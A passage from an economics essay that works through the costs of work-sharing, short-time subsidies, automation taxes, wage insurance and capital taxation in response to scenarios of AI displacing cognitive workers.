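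The harder problem is getting people to agree. Without work-sharing, 82 of every 100 cognitive workers would have kept full-time jobs. Under proportional pay, they would give up 18% of their earnings so that the other 18 could work too. Volkswagen's workers accepted a deal like this when nearly a third of them were surplus and few could be sure of keeping their jobs.

### What a subsidy would cost

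Public money could replace part of the lost pay, as in short-time work. The annual cost is the full-time wage bill × the share of hours lost × the replacement rate. For the extreme scenario, the steps are:

1. Anthropic puts output in 2030 at $44.4 trillion, in 2025 prices. Without AI it would be about $33.5 trillion, of which workers would receive 60%, or $20.1 trillion.
2. Cognitive workers would receive 62.4% of that, about $12.6 trillion, because the model gives everyone the same starting wage. In reality they earn more than average, so this is probably too low.
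3. AI reduces their wage bill by 31%, to $8.7 trillion. That pays for 82.1% of full-time hours, so the full-time bill at the new wage is $10.6 trillion.
4. Multiplying by 17.9% of hours lost gives $1.89 trillion in missing pay. A replacement rate of 60%, as in Germany, brings the cost to $1.13 trillion a year, or 2.6% of national output.

At a replacement rate of 80%, the bill is about $1.5 trillion. If the state tolerates normal unemployment and pays only for the smaller cut of 15.4%, a 60% rate costs $0.95 trillion. The same calculation for the substantial scenario gives only $0.12 trillion. All of these costs would be higher if firms also claimed for hours they had not lost, and the windfalls of 2009 and 2020 suggest that they would claim for many such hours.

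| Cognitive workers, extreme scenario | Weekly hours | Unemployed | Weekly income of someone with a job (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 40 | 17.9% | 88.5 |
| Wage falls until the market clears | 40 | 2.6% | 57.8 |
| Sharing, full pay compensation, elasticity 0.5 | 32.8 | 9.4% | 88.5 |
| Sharing, pay cut in proportion | 32.8 | 0 on paper | 72.7 |
| Sharing, 60% of lost pay replaced | 32.8 | 0 on paper | 82.2 |

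The subsidy is the best of these for most people, but it doesn't fully replace their lost income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level would cost about 9% of national output, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the American public pension and old-age health programmes. The $1.13 trillion covers less than a third of that. Short-time pay compensates for missing hours, but much of the loss here comes from lower wages for the remaining hours.

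Under Germany's rule, employers pay the social contributions on the hours cut. With a 17.9% cut, this would also raise the cost of each remaining hour by about 6%. At an elasticity of 0.5, that increase alone would leave nearly 3% of cognitive workers without jobs.

### An occupation with nothing left to share

The calculation so far spreads the lost work evenly over all cognitive jobs. Suppose instead that AI takes over all the work of 18 in every 100 cognitive workers and none of the work of the other 82. The same number of hours is lost, but employers of the 82 have lost no work, so they could not claim short-time support, and the automated occupations have no hours left to share.

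How much work-sharing can do for an occupation depends on how much of its work survives:

| Share of the occupation's work lost | Hours each if shared | Income with 60% of lost pay replaced | Part of that income from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 33 | 93% | 12% |
| 50% | 20 | 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 4 | 64% | 84% |
| 100% | 0 | 60% | 100% |

In the last row, the worker is on zero-hours short time, as many East Germans were in 1991. Even in the third row, her job has shrunk to half a day a week.

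The 82 could still help by working a shorter week if the displaced people could learn to do the same jobs, as some could. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research finding that workers more exposed to AI are on average better able to change jobs, but that millions of exposed workers, many of them clerical and administrative staff, would struggle to do so.

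### Losses that fall on newcomers

Korinek and colleagues assume that new entrants join the two occupational groups and the unemployed in proportion to each group's size. Their results therefore cannot reflect a hiring slowdown concentrated among young workers, which some of the American evidence already suggests.

Their figures do indicate how far employers could reduce employment without dismissing anyone. In normal times, about 0.63% of cognitive workers leave a job and become unemployed each month. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030, so employers could make the whole cut by not replacing these workers for a little over six months. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 21.5%. Two years without replacing them would cut employment by about 14%, two thirds of that fall, though the actual cut would be smaller because people hold on to their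 jobs when few others are hiring.

Short-time support cannot reach people employers never hire, such as the accounting firm's missing graduates. A shorter week helps them only if employers have to keep recruiting. In the substantial scenario, a firm with 3.9% less work could keep recruiting by cutting its existing staff's week from 40 hours to about 38.4.

### Two years to lose seven hours

The three scenarios are similar until the end of 2027, and almost all the difference between them arises in the following two years. In the extreme scenario, the workweek in cognitive jobs would have to shrink by about seven hours during those two years.

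Few laws have cut hours that fast. France passed a four-hour cut in 1998 but didn't extend it to small firms until 2002, and Mexico is phasing in an eight-hour cut over four years. If Congress passed the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act on 1 January 2027, the overtime threshold would reach 32 hours in January 2031, a year after the scenario ends. Congress would also have to act before it knew which path the country was on. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Anton Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing, although other economic shocks could obscure the early signals, according to the article.

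Slower displacement would be far easier to handle. In the most disruptive of four scenarios by Dynan and colleagues, AI eliminates 6% of jobs over thirty years. Sharing the remaining work would shorten the workweek from 40 hours to 37.6, a reduction of less than five minutes each year. American working hours fell faster than that for a century and a half.

Short-time work can expand fast enough for the extreme scenario, as it did in Europe in the spring of 2020, and an 18% cut in hours would qualify in the American states that have a scheme. But a recession usually eases while the subsidy runs, whereas this shock would be larger when the subsidy ended than when it began. A 24-month subsidy that started in January 2028 would expire in January 2030, when unemployment among cognitive workers would be at its highest and AI would still be taking over more work.

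If firms then dismissed their surplus staff all at once, each worker would find it harder to get a new job. In the model's hiring formula, a job seeker has a 44% chance of being hired in a given month when there is one opening per seeker. If the number of seekers triples and the number of openings stays the same, total hiring rises by less than half, so each person's chance drops to 21%. More of the dismissed workers would find jobs if the dismissals were spread over several years. A government that subsidises hours in a lasting shock therefore needs to reduce the payment gradually. It could also let the shorter week continue without a subsidy, at 82% of full-time pay.

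### The case for buying time

Two models of automation give a reason to slow it down even when everyone knows the change is permanent, although economists usually argue against propping up jobs that will not return.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, start from the fact that workers leave disrupted occupations slowly. From the careers of Americans in routine jobs after 1985, such as clerks and production workers, they estimate a rate of just 2.7% a year. Those who have not yet moved compete with a machine that gets cheaper every year, and their wage falls with its price. A temporary tax on the machine keeps their wage up while most of them are still there. The best tax is higher when:

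- the pay of the people still in the occupation is large compared with spending on the machines
- an extra dollar is worth much more to them than to the average person
- using more machines pushes their wage down sharply

As people move out or retire, the first of these shrinks towards zero, and so does the tax. For routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo arrive at a tax of 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, phased out over the following decades. Automation left the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lives, but with the tax they would have come out as much as 1% ahead.

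Lehr and Restrepo find no welfare gain from slower technological progress in this case. A small tax raises revenue and discourages only the machines that barely pay for themselves, while slower progress makes every machine less productive and raises no revenue.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, recommend a similar policy without any concern for equality. A displaced worker expects to earn more once she has found a new occupation, so she would like to borrow, but banks won't lend to her. When firms decide how fast to automate, they ignore that they are cutting her income when she most needs it. Beraja and Zorzi find that the best policy lengthens the half-life of the transition, the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 years to 22. The tax that achieves this starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers whose jobs are automated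 gain the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and society gains 0.2% overall.

Both models include a tax on machines, but neither includes a shorter week. Their reasoning partly applies to subsidised hours, because short-time pay also reaches displaced workers early. It may even be better targeted than the alternatives. Lehr and Restrepo find no case for taxing automation if the government can pay the affected workers directly, but they doubt that it can identify them. They cite an estimate that the American programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one cent per dollar of lost earnings. A short-time scheme pays only where an employer reports lost hours, which are a rough but usable sign of who has been affected.

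If 2.7% of workers change occupation each year, only about 5% would have moved by the time a 24-month subsidy ended. Including retirement and the arrival of new generations, which Lehr and Restrepo put at 2% a year, raises the figure to 9%. They argue for help that declines gradually over decades, but no government has run short-time work that way.

### What delay costs

However, keeping people in their current occupations also loses output. In the extreme scenario, other occupations pay about 50% more than cognitive ones. If a cognitive worker on shared hours leaves for one of them, her colleagues can each work a few minutes longer to make up her work, and the economy gains everything she produces in her new job. A subsidy that persuades her to stay another year loses a full year of that gain.

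But keeping a worker in her job wastes nothing if no one else would have hired her, so the loss depends on which workers could move to other kinds of work. Among unemployed sales and office workers who find a job, 28% find it outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. Work-sharing is therefore more likely to delay useful moves among sales and office workers. For managers and professionals, the main risk is that the subsidy has no natural end.

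Under Lehr and Restrepo's formula, help should be phased out sooner when it discourages people from moving. Gradually reducing support gives workers a reason to prepare while still protecting them in the worst early years. In the German study of 2012, extra months of short-time pay mostly raised wages and saved few if any jobs, which is another reason not to offer a long subsidy at a flat rate.

A government could also pay people to move to new jobs through wage insurance, which tops up the earnings of someone who takes a worse-paid job. Unlike short-time benefits, which a worker loses by taking a new job, wage insurance is paid only to those who take one. Under the American trade programme, workers aged 50 and over received half the difference between their old and new wage for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings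 in the short run.

### Unemployment insurance

At the same replacement rate, unemployment insurance and subsidised work-sharing cost the same, because they replace pay for the same number of lost hours. If 18 of 100 cognitive workers lose their jobs and receive 60% of their pay, the 100 together get 93% of their full-time earnings. If all 100 instead share the remaining work and receive 60% of the pay they lose, the total is the same, but each worker loses 7% instead of 18 of them losing 40%. Workers who don't know whether they would lose their jobs should therefore prefer sharing, while for those sure of keeping theirs, the only benefit is more free time.

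American unemployment insurance is much less generous than this. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, it pays for up to 26 weeks in most states but only 12 in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina. In some states it replaces less than 15% of the average weekly wage. Almost three quarters of potentially eligible people did not apply in 2022. The median answer in a survey by Korinek and colleagues implied that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, two months longer than most states pay benefits.

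Still, for someone whose occupation has disappeared, unemployment insurance remains the better fit, as it was in earlier structural shocks.

### Income from capital

Work-sharing does not change how much income goes to workers as a whole. In the extreme scenario, workers together earn about $20.1 trillion, almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while national output is nearly $11 trillion, or a third, higher. All of the increase goes to the owners of capital. Even if Americans shared every hour of paid work perfectly, the average worker would be no richer than without AI.

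Financing the $1.13 trillion subsidy from pay would take 5.6% of all workers' earnings, including the electricians'. Capital owners could bear it more easily, although part of their extra income only replaces worn-out equipment. After depreciation, owners would gain about $7.5 trillion a year by the model's figures. Dynan and colleagues assume in their own scenario that the government would collect about 15% of new capital income from AI under present law. At that rate, taxing the gain would raise $1.1 trillion, almost exactly the cost of the subsidy, leaving nothing from this source for people who have no job to share.

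Helping them too would require higher taxes on capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion, or two thirds of the owners' gain. They warn that higher taxes on capital reduce investment and that capital can move abroad. Both would hurt workers as well. When Korinek and colleagues assume that investment responds only weakly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9% below its no-AI level instead of 10% above.

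The gains available to tax may also be much smaller. In one version of the model, AI replaces many people but does their work only a little more cheaply. Output rises by 7%, workers' total income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain. There would be the same shortage of paid hours to share, and far less public money to top up wages.

Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67% thought a world where robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need work for purpose and dignity. Asked how to provide incomes in such a world, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% a monthly payment to everyone. Dynan and colleagues list shorter weeks as a possible response to permanent job loss, if displaced people can do the work that others give up. Where they can, taxes on capital could pay for a 33-hour week that keeps most people in a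 job. A translator or bookkeeper whose whole occupation has gone would instead need direct payments or a public job, such as caring for children or older people.
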